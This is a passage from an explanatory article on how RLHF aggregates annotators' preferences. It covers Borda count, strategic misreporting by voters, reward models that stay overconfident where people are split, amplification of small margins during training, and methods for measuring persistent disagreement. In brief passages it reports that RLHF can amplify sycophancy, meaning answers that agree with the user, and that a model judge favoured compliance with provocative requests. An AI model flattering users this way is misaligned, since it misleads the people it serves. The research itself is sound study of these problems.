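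In another of their experiments, they relabelled HH-RLHF with votes from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the pooled votes. Its rankings matched the users' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, even though the users were designed to disagree. Some of the errors may come from imperfect training rather than the voting rule.

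### Voting against one's own opinion

Annotators who understand Borda count can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness, long known in the theory of voting, carries over to preference learning.

Suppose five annotators compare responses X, Y and Z. Three prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other two prefer Y to X and X to Z. If everyone is honest, X has a Borda count of 0.70 and Y has 0.63, so the reward model ranks X first. But if the two who favour Y claim to prefer Z to X, X's count falls to 0.57 and Y wins, even though all five consider Z the worst response and nobody has changed their vote between X and Y.

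This would be hard to do in most annotation projects. Workers would need to know which responses compete with their favourite and how others are likely to vote, and hired crowdworkers have little reason to care. It seems a more realistic concern where a company trains on its own users' votes and an organised group wants to influence the outcome.

People could still misreport their preferences if the chatbot company instead asked how strongly they feel and averaged the ratings. For example, a customer who gains 1 unit from leaving out the grant could report a gain of 10.

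### Is Borda count the wrong rule?

The arithmetic that makes Borda count look bad in the college-aid example can also make average utility look bad. In another case from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, valuing it at 1 against 0.5 for the alternative. The remaining 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Average utility favours the alternative, 0.5 against −0.1, while Borda count favours the majority's choice. Many readers will side with the minority if the response is a racial slur, but they may not if it is an accurate account of evolution, even though the numbers are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Borda count limits how far a small group with strong preferences can sway the result.

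A compromise can also be worth choosing. The medium summary gives everyone a utility of 1, while the long and short summaries each give one group 4 and the other two nothing. Someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the medium summary, despite its lower average utility.

Borda count also suits the data because a developer can calculate it from pairwise vote shares alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, up to rescaling, no other rule that awards points by position in a ranking has this property. Copeland's rule, which instead counts how many rivals a response beats by majority, also needs only vote shares and would choose a in the three-response example. A developer who trained a model to predict vote shares directly could apply either rule afterwards.

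Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a voting rule can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average the rule achieves. In the college-aid example the ratio is 2 / 0.8, or 2.5. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter β that sets how decisive they are. At β = 5, an annotator picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and their formulas give Borda count a distortion of at most 6.4. With one anonymous comparison per person and many responses, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. If annotators always pick the response they value more, the distortion of Borda count has no upper limit.

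That is a partial defence, and it depends on two conditions. First, the assistant must be able to move freely to the top-ranked response. When training has to keep it close to its starting point, as RLHF normally does, Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Second, developers must draw the two responses in a pair independently. If they don't, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see a risk of this on LMArena, which fits the same formula to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback gives the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It looks for an assistant whose responses win at least half the votes, on average, against any other assistant that the limit on drift allows.

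Shirali and colleagues make a more basic case for average utility. As before, adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged, so a sensible way to combine the groups' scores should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. Ranking responses by their lowest group score fails this test. If response x scores 1 with the first group and 4 with the second, and y scores 2 and 3, the lowest scores are 1 and 2, so y wins. Adding 5 to the first group's scores changes the lowest scores to 4 and 3, so x wins.

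An average passes this test because the added constant raises every response equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only affine rules pass, meaning rules that take a weighted sum of the groups' scores and add a constant. They regard weighting each person equally as the natural choice. The test also counts against the egalitarian argument for the medium summary, which relied on comparing one group's level of utility with another's.

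The proof doesn't exclude Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues point out in a footnote. It covers rules that calculate a response's combined score from the groups' scores for that response alone, whereas Borda count also uses their scores for its rivals. Borda count gives the same ranking whichever constants one uses. The objection to it is that the ranking can change with the contents of the pool. Someone who thinks a response should be judged against the available alternatives may accept that, but would then have to justify the choice of pool, and few developers choose theirs with this in mind.

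Averaging utilities has its own problem, because a person's utilities in the Bradley-Terry model reflect how consistently they choose. Someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a margin of 4.6, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a margin of 1, so the first person has more than four times the influence on the average. But the first person may just be more decisive, and the second may care deeply but find the choice hard. Averaging treats consistency as a measure of how strongly people care, and there is no way to tell from the votes whether that is right.

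The affine result also does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregate a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. If the low-income students gain 3 units from hearing about the grant, leaving it out still wins by 0.8 to 0.6 under equal weights. Counting each of those students twice would reverse the decision.

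## Why a reward model looks confident where annotators are split

Borda count determines the order of the scores. A developer might still hope that the size of the margin shows how close the vote was, so that near-ties would point to the questions on which people disagree. The case against relying on this has four parts:

1. A majority label leaves out the vote share.
2. A model with one score per response gives the same near-tie to two responses that everyone finds equally good and to two that split people down the middle.
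3. Trained reward models mostly don't give near-ties on split votes. They predict a clear winner.
4. Training an assistant on the scores enlarges whatever margin is left.

The claim that trained models predict clear winners is empirical, and it is the easiest to dispute. The rest is mostly mathematics.

### What a majority label teaches

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a dataset keeps only the majority vote of three annotators. Three randomly chosen annotators produce a majority for A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A model that sees many pairs like this one and fits their labels perfectly will therefore predict 65% instead of 60%, because it has learned how often a panel's majority favours A rather than how often a person does. With 25 annotators per pair, it would predict 85%. Paying for more annotators therefore makes the majority label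 more reliable but moves the model's prediction further from the share of people who prefer A.

Majority labels can preserve some information about close votes. If people are evenly split, the majority will favour A in about half of all panels, so a training set with many similar pairs will contain conflicting labels, and the best prediction is still 50%. But each pair usually appears with a single label, and the loss on that pair alone keeps falling as the margin grows. The model can recover the split only if it treats the pair as one of a group whose labels conflict.

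### Two meanings of a zero margin

If two necklace answers differed by one comma, annotators forced to choose would pick at random, and the vote would come out near 50%. The vote would also be 50% on the MultiPref prompt about physically disciplining a pet if half the annotators firmly preferred the response that lists methods and the other half firmly preferred the one that rejects them all. The best-fitting margin is 0 in both cases. A developer who takes a zero margin to mean that either answer will do would be right in the first case but wrong in the second, where every annotator has a firm preference.

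The same is true of any small margin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin.

This limit applies even to a perfectly trained model, so Zhang and colleagues set a lower standard for reward models. On a pair that divides annotators, the model should predict a tie, or at least a smaller margin than on a pair where they agree. If a model met this standard, a developer couldn't learn from its scores why a pair was nearly tied, but could use them to choose which pairs to examine.

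### The objection from the loss function

In theory, ordinary training should meet that standard if it uses every vote. The slope of the loss for one pair, as in the Borda proof, is the predicted vote share minus the observed one, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. For an even split, that means a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 1.39 would raise the loss to 0.92. On this view, overconfidence comes from majority labels or poor training, not from reward models as such.

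The derivation is correct for a single pair, but like the Borda theorem, it describes an ideal case. Real reward models are trained on a few votes per pair and have to generalise to pairs outside their training data, so we have to check how close they come to that ideal.

### Margins on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the individual annotations of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a rating difference of one point counted as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

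They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they recorded the predicted probability that the higher-scored response would win. The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels gave these averages:

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
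| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Annotators were divided | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Most annotators reported a tie | 66% | 67% |

The measure always takes the response that the model prefers, so its average exceeds 50% unless every margin is 0. Ties are therefore a better baseline for the middle row than 50%. The models had learned to shrink the margin when annotators considered two responses equal, but on MultiPref they were as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 they were slightly less confident about divided pairs, but their confidence was still closer to the level for agreed pairs than to the level for ties.

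Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref, the average prediction fell to 67% for agreed pairs and 58% for ties. On HelpSteer2, it fell to 72% and 63%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models' margins distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones, using a small margin as a sign of division. For this test, they counted only pairs with significant preferences on both sides as divided. They calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that this detector ranks a random divided pair above a random agreed one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

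| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 0.400 | not tested |

The last two are large public reward models. Zhang and colleagues tested them only on MultiPref because both had been trained on HelpSteer2. If the MultiPref test set has the same proportions as the full dataset, only about 55 of its 500 pairs have significant preferences on both sides, so these figures have a standard error of about 0.04. Most of them are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but Nemotron's 0.400 is low enough to suggest that its margins tend to be larger on divided pairs.

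The loss on individual votes is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the vote share. In practice, though, models trained with this loss produced margins that carried almost no information about which pairs had divided the annotators.

Zhang and colleagues also trained regression models, which predict the helpfulness rating of each response. When the models were trained on aggregated labels, their predicted ratings for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on divided pairs. The average difference was 1.34 where annotators had significant preferences on both sides. If this difference reflected how closely people were split, it should be smallest on those pairs.

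### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to compare two responses, to score a benchmark or produce training data. The model can declare a tie if neither response is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues tested the judging prompt of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of pairs they agreed on, but on only 42.6% of pairs the annotators rated as ties. The figures were closer together on HelpSteer2, at 57.3% for divided pairs, 64.6% for agreed pairs and 51.9% for ties. When annotators had significant preferences on both sides, the judge picked a winner 76.0% of the time on MultiPref and 65.0% on HelpSteer2.

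Many divided pairs have a majority, so picking a winner on them isn't always a mistake. But the judge also favoured particular kinds of response. Where annotators were divided between a response that complied with a provocative request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it preferred refusals that suggested professional help or another solution to those that only said the model could not comply. On ambiguous requests, responses covering several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while those asking for clarification averaged 6.94.

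These preferences can penalise an assistant for following a company's deliberate policy, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority would consider compliance unsafe, or asking a question before answering a vague request. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, for the prompts most likely to divide people, and inspected the top 50. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. In six cases a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five of them.

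### Evidence from other data

Three to five annotators give only a rough picture of how a larger group would vote. Even when people are evenly split, four annotators will agree unanimously one time in eight, so some of the agreed pairs in MultiPref are probably contested. These errors make any detector look worse than it is.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reduced this problem by collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six top-ranked reward models and four language-model judges. They also tested 56 ordinary language models, scoring each response by how well the model predicted it. For all three kinds of model, the correlation with human ratings dropped substantially on the responses that raters disagreed about most, and it also dropped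 on responses of similar quality.

Part of the second drop is an artefact of the method, because keeping only responses with similar average ratings leaves little variation for the scores to predict. The most contested subset is also small, with only 15 responses (the top 2% of 750). The study gives good reason to think that scores are less informative on contested responses, but a lower correlation doesn't show that the scores are overconfident.

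Research on content moderation examines confidence more directly, though in classifiers that label one text at a time instead of reward models. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The workers disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

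Of three classifiers based on the language model BERT, one was trained on majority labels, one on vote shares, and one with a separate output for each annotator. The majority-label classifier matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of split ones. The drop was almost the same for the vote-share classifier, at 22 points, and was 28 points for the one with separate outputs. But even an excellent classifier would do worse on split posts, because the majority among three people depends partly on chance when opinion is divided.

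On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", every vote is 2 to 1, so when a classifier disagrees with the majority, at most one of the three workers chose its answer. The majority-label classifier was on average 71% confident in these answers. Training on vote shares lowered this to 65%, and averaging the separate outputs lowered it to 50%. Any classifier looks overconfident when judged only on its errors, but the differences among the three suggest that majority labels made the overconfidence worse. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test reward models, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

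Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used a much larger set of 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the fraction of raters who called it toxic. He asked a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text whether each comment was toxic. The model's uncertainty had almost no relationship to how much raters disagreed, although its answers would have been closest to 50% on the most divisive comments if its confidence reflected human opinion. Its uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.04 with disagreement and an AUROC of 0.457 for identifying the most contested quarter of comments. Where the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, an average of only 49% of raters agreed. For one comment, which thanked someone for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", the model gave a 96% probability, but only 59% of raters called it toxic.

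The same study contains the best evidence against a general claim about overconfidence, because it shows that majority labels evidently don't always hide a close vote. A simple logistic regression trained on the majority labels of these comments detected disagreement on held-out comments with an AUROC of 0.70. Specialised toxicity classifiers trained on the same collection reached 0.70 to 0.77 on a smaller sample, though their training data probably included the test comments.

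### Why the margins stay large

The toxicity result and the failure of the models trained on every vote both make it harder to explain what Zhang and colleagues found by majority labels alone. Several other explanations are possible, and they are compatible with each other.

The simplest explanation is that each pair gets too few votes. If 50% of people prefer A but the dataset contains only one vote, the best fit to that vote is an infinite margin between the two rewards. With four votes, a 3 to 1 split in either direction is more likely than a tie. A flexible network can fit these chance results, especially if it trains on the same votes repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to ten passes through the data but kept the version that performed best in regular checks, which should limit this overfitting. None of the experiments above varied the number of votes per pair while holding everything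 else fixed, so this explanation remains largely untested.

Another explanation is that the network has to predict votes from features that many pairs share. Suppose longer answers win 80% of votes overall but only 50% on questions about gifts. A model that has learned the general rule but not the exception will predict 80% on gift questions too, however many people vote on each pair. On this account, the margin mostly depends on how much two responses differ in length, format or how fully they comply with the request. Responses that annotators call tied differ little, so their margins are small. Responses that divide annotators often differ a lot, because people need something to disagree about, so their margins can be as large as those of pairs that annotators agree on.

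This fits the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results, including the larger rating gaps on strongly divided pairs, but they did not test it. It may also explain the better results on toxicity. Comments can be arranged on a rough scale from harmless to abusive, and raters tend to disagree about those in the middle. A classifier is also uncertain about comments it places near the middle, so its uncertainty tends to match the raters' disagreement. Preference pairs can't be arranged this way, because two responses can be very different and still divide people evenly.

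A third possible cause is that the model outputs only one number per response, and researchers have tested this explanation more than the other two. If it is correct, a model that outputs a distribution of scores should do better. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models, built on the same base network, detected disagreement with an AUROC of up to 0.65, so the text of a pair contains some information about whether people will disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also reports that a model with a richer output produced distributions with several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 examples that divided human raters. But both comparisons changed the training method as well as the form of the output. Fang and colleagues found that a model with a learned mean and variance was about as accurate and well calibrated as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares.

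Some of the overconfidence comes from the scale of the model's raw outputs. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of these outputs by one number, chosen so that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) applied this to a model trained only on majority labels to rate the severity of cyberbullying. Scaling closed about half the gap between the model's predictions and the best achievable match to the annotators' votes, even though the scaling number was also fitted to majority labels.

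Dividing every margin by a constant would be an easy improvement for reward models, but it can't solve the problem with divided pairs because it leaves the order of the margins unchanged. If every margin were halved, a detector with an AUROC of 0.44 would still have an AUROC of 0.44. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the usual method assumes each item has one correct label. It argues that a model that is highly confident when annotators are evenly split is not calibrated in any meaningful sense, even if it has picked the majority's answer.

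Fang and colleagues also found that Bradley-Terry models produced smaller margins when trained on vote shares than on majority labels, using four datasets with several judgments per pair. Majority labels also tended to produce worse-calibrated predictions. For models trained on MultiPref and tested on PPE-P, a separate benchmark, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with vote shares. There were exceptions, and on another benchmark the majority-label model trained on MultiPref did slightly better.

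### How optimisation enlarges a small margin

Suppose a reward model did reproduce the vote share exactly. If 55% of people prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B, the margin m is log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Optimal training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(m/β), where β is the drift penalty. At β = 0.05, that factor is e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55. An assistant that started equally likely to give either answer would end up giving A 98% of the time.

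*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) states this as a proposition about two-answer cases. The optimal assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times its vote share raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1 or 0.01, training raises each vote share to the 10th or 100th power. The table shows how often the optimal assistant gives answer A when both answers start out equally likely.

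| Vote for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Only an exact tie avoids this amplification. At β = 0.01, a 51–49 split is enough to nearly eliminate the less popular answer. This applies to trivial choices too. If someone has almost no preference between two synonyms, the optimal assistant can still use one of them nearly all the time. The table also assumes accurate margins, whereas the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment predicted about an 80% win on divided MultiPref pairs. At β = 0.05, a prediction of 80% multiplies the favored answer's odds by about a trillion.

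*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), an early account of what it calls "preference collapse", explains that the amplification would occur even with a perfect reward model. It also points out that β can correct for an imperfect one. If every margin were twice as large as it should be, setting β to 2 would restore the original vote shares. But β, like temperature scaling, applies equally to every pair. A value high enough to preserve a 55 to 45 split would also weaken training on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether an answer should contain invented facts.

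Real prompts have many possible answers, which complicates the arithmetic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which annotators usually prefer answers that agree with the user, yet those answers have lower fitted scores on average. Training therefore does not always favour the type of answer that wins most comparisons. Suppose all compliant answers to a request score 0, while 99% of refusals score −1 and the other 1%, which are unusually tactful, score 1. A random refusal beats a compliant answer only 27% of the time. At β = 0.05, however, the optimal assistant almost always gives a tactful refusal, because training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. The assistant's behaviour is just as one-sided, although it now favours the minority's type of answer.

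The table gives a limit that actual training may not reach. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, reward models trained on vote shares and on majority labels performed similarly in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the margin matters, the majority-label model's results quickly deteriorated, as judged by a larger reward model. That fits the idea that inflated margins do harm during optimisation. But the mean-and-variance model also deteriorated, even though it was trained on vote shares, so the labels cannot be the only cause.

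The behaviour of released chatbots is also consistent with amplification. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 responses to the request "Write a metaphor about time". Nearly all the responses fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The study did not establish the cause, and similar pretraining data could produce the same convergence without reward models.

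One can also defend amplification. If an assistant must give a single answer and knows nothing about the user, always giving A satisfies 55% of people. Matching the vote by giving A 55% of the time would satisfy only 50.5%, because some people who prefer A would get B and vice versa. For a question about necklaces, the majority's answer may well be the best single guess. But assistants can also give both answers or ask what the user wants, and a developer needs to know that people are split to decide when that is worth the extra effort.

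## Three things a split vote can mean

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the same prompt and split 50 to 50. At least three different populations could produce this result.

A split vote might mean that every annotator is answering at random. An annotator comparing two long essays may choose A one day because she notices its clear opening, and B another day because she notices its better examples. Each vote is then a noisy measurement, and the usual remedy is to collect more votes and average them. If the votes still split evenly, the developer loses little by choosing either essay.

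The voters might instead form two camps with firm, opposing views, as in the pet-discipline example. More votes would only confirm the split. The developer has to choose between tailoring the answer to the user, presenting both views and adopting a policy that half the voters dislike.

A split vote can also mean that the annotators had no preference but the form required them to pick, as with the necklace answers that differed by one comma. Neither averaging nor tailoring helps here. Both answers may be fine, or the annotators may have found them impossible to compare, in which case the developer should ask a different question.

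### What a vote share leaves open

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that anonymous forced choices can't tell these populations apart, however many votes there are. They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. For a given pair of responses, each annotator z has an average answer m(z) between −1 and 1, and a probability a(z) of having no preference. Someone who prefers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has m = 0.8 and a = 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

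- The net preference, μ, is the average of m(z) over all annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m(z), so it measures how far annotators' average answers differ from each other.
- The share without a preference, α, is the average of a(z).

| Population behind a 50 to 50 vote | μ | τ | α | Chance that one person's two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
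| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin when the form forces them to choose. The vote share for A is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. Unlimited votes therefore identify μ, meaning that they determine its value, but τ and α can lie anywhere within these limits:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

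A 60 to 40 vote has a net preference of 0.2. The share without a preference, α, could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and persistent disagreement, τ, could be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. A more lopsided vote narrows both ranges. At 95 to 5, α can't exceed 0.1 and τ can't exceed 0.19.

The limits come from a constraint on each annotator. Someone who has no preference a fifth of the time can't have an average answer above 0.8 or below −0.8. In general, |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z), and averaging over annotators gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Because |m(z)| is at most 1, m(z)² ≤ |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z). The average of m(z)² is τ + μ², so τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α.

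The rest of the proof constructs a population for every combination within the limits. For a 60 to 40 vote with α = 0.2, τ is 0 if all annotators are alike, each preferring A 50% of the time, B 30% and neither 20%. If instead 50% of annotators always prefer A, 30% always prefer B and 20% never have a preference, τ reaches its maximum of 0.76. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between, and every mixture produces a 60 to 40 vote.

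If two populations have the same vote share, a test that uses only the votes will therefore be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Related limits apply to the variance of a response's scores and to types of annotator, as later sections explain.

### Asking twice, and allowing no preference

Persistent disagreement becomes identifiable if some annotators answer the same question twice. Multiply two answers together, each coded as +1 or −1, and the product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. For two different annotators, the average product is μ². For one annotator answering twice, it is the average of m(z)², or μ² + τ. The chances of a mismatch are therefore

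D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2 between two people, and D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2 within one person.

Subtracting one from the other gives D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

In a 60 to 40 vote, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Suppose 12% of annotators change their answer when asked again. The gap between these two rates is 36 percentage points, so τ is 0.72. The highest possible τ for this vote is 0.96, so three quarters of the disagreement between annotators is persistent.

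Repeat answers still don't show how many people lack a preference. The figures of 48% and 12% could arise if 61% of annotators preferred A, 39% preferred B, and all of them chose the other side by mistake about 6% of the time. The same figures would result if 48% always preferred A, 28% always preferred B, and the other 24% had no preference and chose at random each time.

A "no preference" button separates these two cases, because nobody in the first population would press it and 24% of the second would. The button alone identifies α and μ but not τ, because the shares of 48%, 28% and 24% could also come from identical annotators who each give the three answers at those rates. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeat questions and the button together identify all three.

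Many preference forms already let people mark a tie, since the common five-point scale includes one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared different chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties. Developers lose the ties when they reduce the data to chosen and rejected responses.

One button also merges different reasons for not choosing. An annotator may think two answers are equally good, or may be unable to weigh a tactful refusal against a blunt but useful reply. The developer can assume that either answer will do in the first case but not in the second. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button reveals only the combined total of these responses, so a form needs separate options to distinguish a tie from an impossible comparison.

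People with no preference may not choose between A and B as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the remaining 20% have no preference but all pick A because it is longer. The vote is 60 to 40 even though the net preference is zero. If we don't know how people break ties, forced choices don't even identify μ.

### When annotators remember their answers

The identity for repeat questions assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from her stable tendencies. If people remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, they contradict themselves less often, and the formula overstates how firm their preferences are.

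The error can be large. Suppose every annotator picks A at random 60% of the time, so that true persistent disagreement is 0 and people should contradict themselves in 48% of repeats. If they remember and copy their first answer three quarters of the time, they contradict themselves in only 12%. The formula then gives τ = 0.72, the same as in the example with real disagreement. It would have a similar effect if, when undecided, some people always picked the longer answer and others always picked the shorter one.

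A longer gap between the two questions makes copying less likely, but gives people more time to change their minds. That would make them disagree with their own earlier answers more often and lower the estimate.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, which satisfied these assumptions by design, and did not train a reward model. They simulated pairs that called for averaging, personalising or asking for richer feedback, and gave all three kinds the same set of vote shares. With 512 single votes per pair, a rule that used only those votes did little better than chance. Adding repeat answers revealed the camps, and adding abstentions revealed the pairs on which many people had no preference. The rule reliably identified all three actions only when it had both.

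The method also needs far more answers per pair than most datasets contain. With 500 single votes and 100 repeated ones, the paper's variance formulas give a standard error of about 0.07 for τ in the 60 to 40 example. MultiPref has four votes per pair, each from a different person. A developer could average the identity over many pairs, which takes fewer repeats per pair, but that would show only how persistent disagreement is in general, not which questions cause it.

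### Repeat answers from real people

Some studies have asked people the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

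Participants gave their own more common answer 86% to 88% of the time on average for three choices designed to be controversial, and at least 99% of the time for three uncontroversial ones. If someone gives her usual answer with frequency s, two of her answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). The published averages and standard deviations of s are therefore enough to estimate how often a person's own answers differ, and to apply the identity to real answers.

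| Vote between the patients | Two people disagree | One person's answers differ | Estimated τ | Persistent part of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 to 37 | 47% | 20% | 0.52 | 56% |
| 53 to 47 | 50% | 19% | 0.61 | 61% |
| 72 to 28 | 40% | 17% | 0.47 | 58% |

The estimates of τ use unrounded figures, and correcting for the limited number of repeats would lower them by about 0.02. On these choices, a little over half of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. Participants may have recognised some of the repeats despite the shuffling, which would make the true share lower. The form also lacked a "no preference" button, so some of the instability may come from people who saw no reason to favour either patient.

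Other tasks seem to produce less stable answers. Annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with each other was about 0.32. The small gap suggests that most of their disagreement wasn't persistent, although some may have changed their labels because they had improved at the task.

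In the test closest to ordinary preference data, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and fell to 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. The identity can't be applied here because nobody else judged the same pairs.

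### What annotators disagree about

Even without repeat answers, researchers can read the responses and look for what might have divided people. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of divided votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
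| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 divided pairs from each dataset. Three of them labelled 50 more pairs from each and agreed moderately well. In samples this small, a figure of 20% has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

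Much of the disagreement is about presentation. Length, format, taste and complexity account for about half of the recorded causes in MultiPref and two thirds in HelpSteer2. For example, people disagreed about whether to describe two styles of hot pot in a numbered list or under headings, and about which of two recipes for refried beans better imitated the poem "Jabberwocky".

Disagreements over safety and refusals are closer to disputes about values. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response helps and the other declines. In another pair, both responses push back on a prompt claiming that Latinos are privileged, but one is more blunt. The four categories covering safety, capabilities and refusals account for over a quarter of the causes of disagreement in MultiPref but only about 5% in HelpSteer2. How often a dataset's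 splits involve values evidently depends on which prompts its makers collected.

You can't tell from the cause of a vote which kind of population produced it. Someone may always want short answers, or want them only when she's in a hurry. A stable taste counts towards persistent disagreement just as a moral conviction does, and so does a stable but unusual reading of the instructions. A high τ means that the split would return, but someone still has to look at the responses to judge whether the disagreement matters.

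### Do the votes express preferences?

Two papers from 2026 question whether a split vote shows a conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

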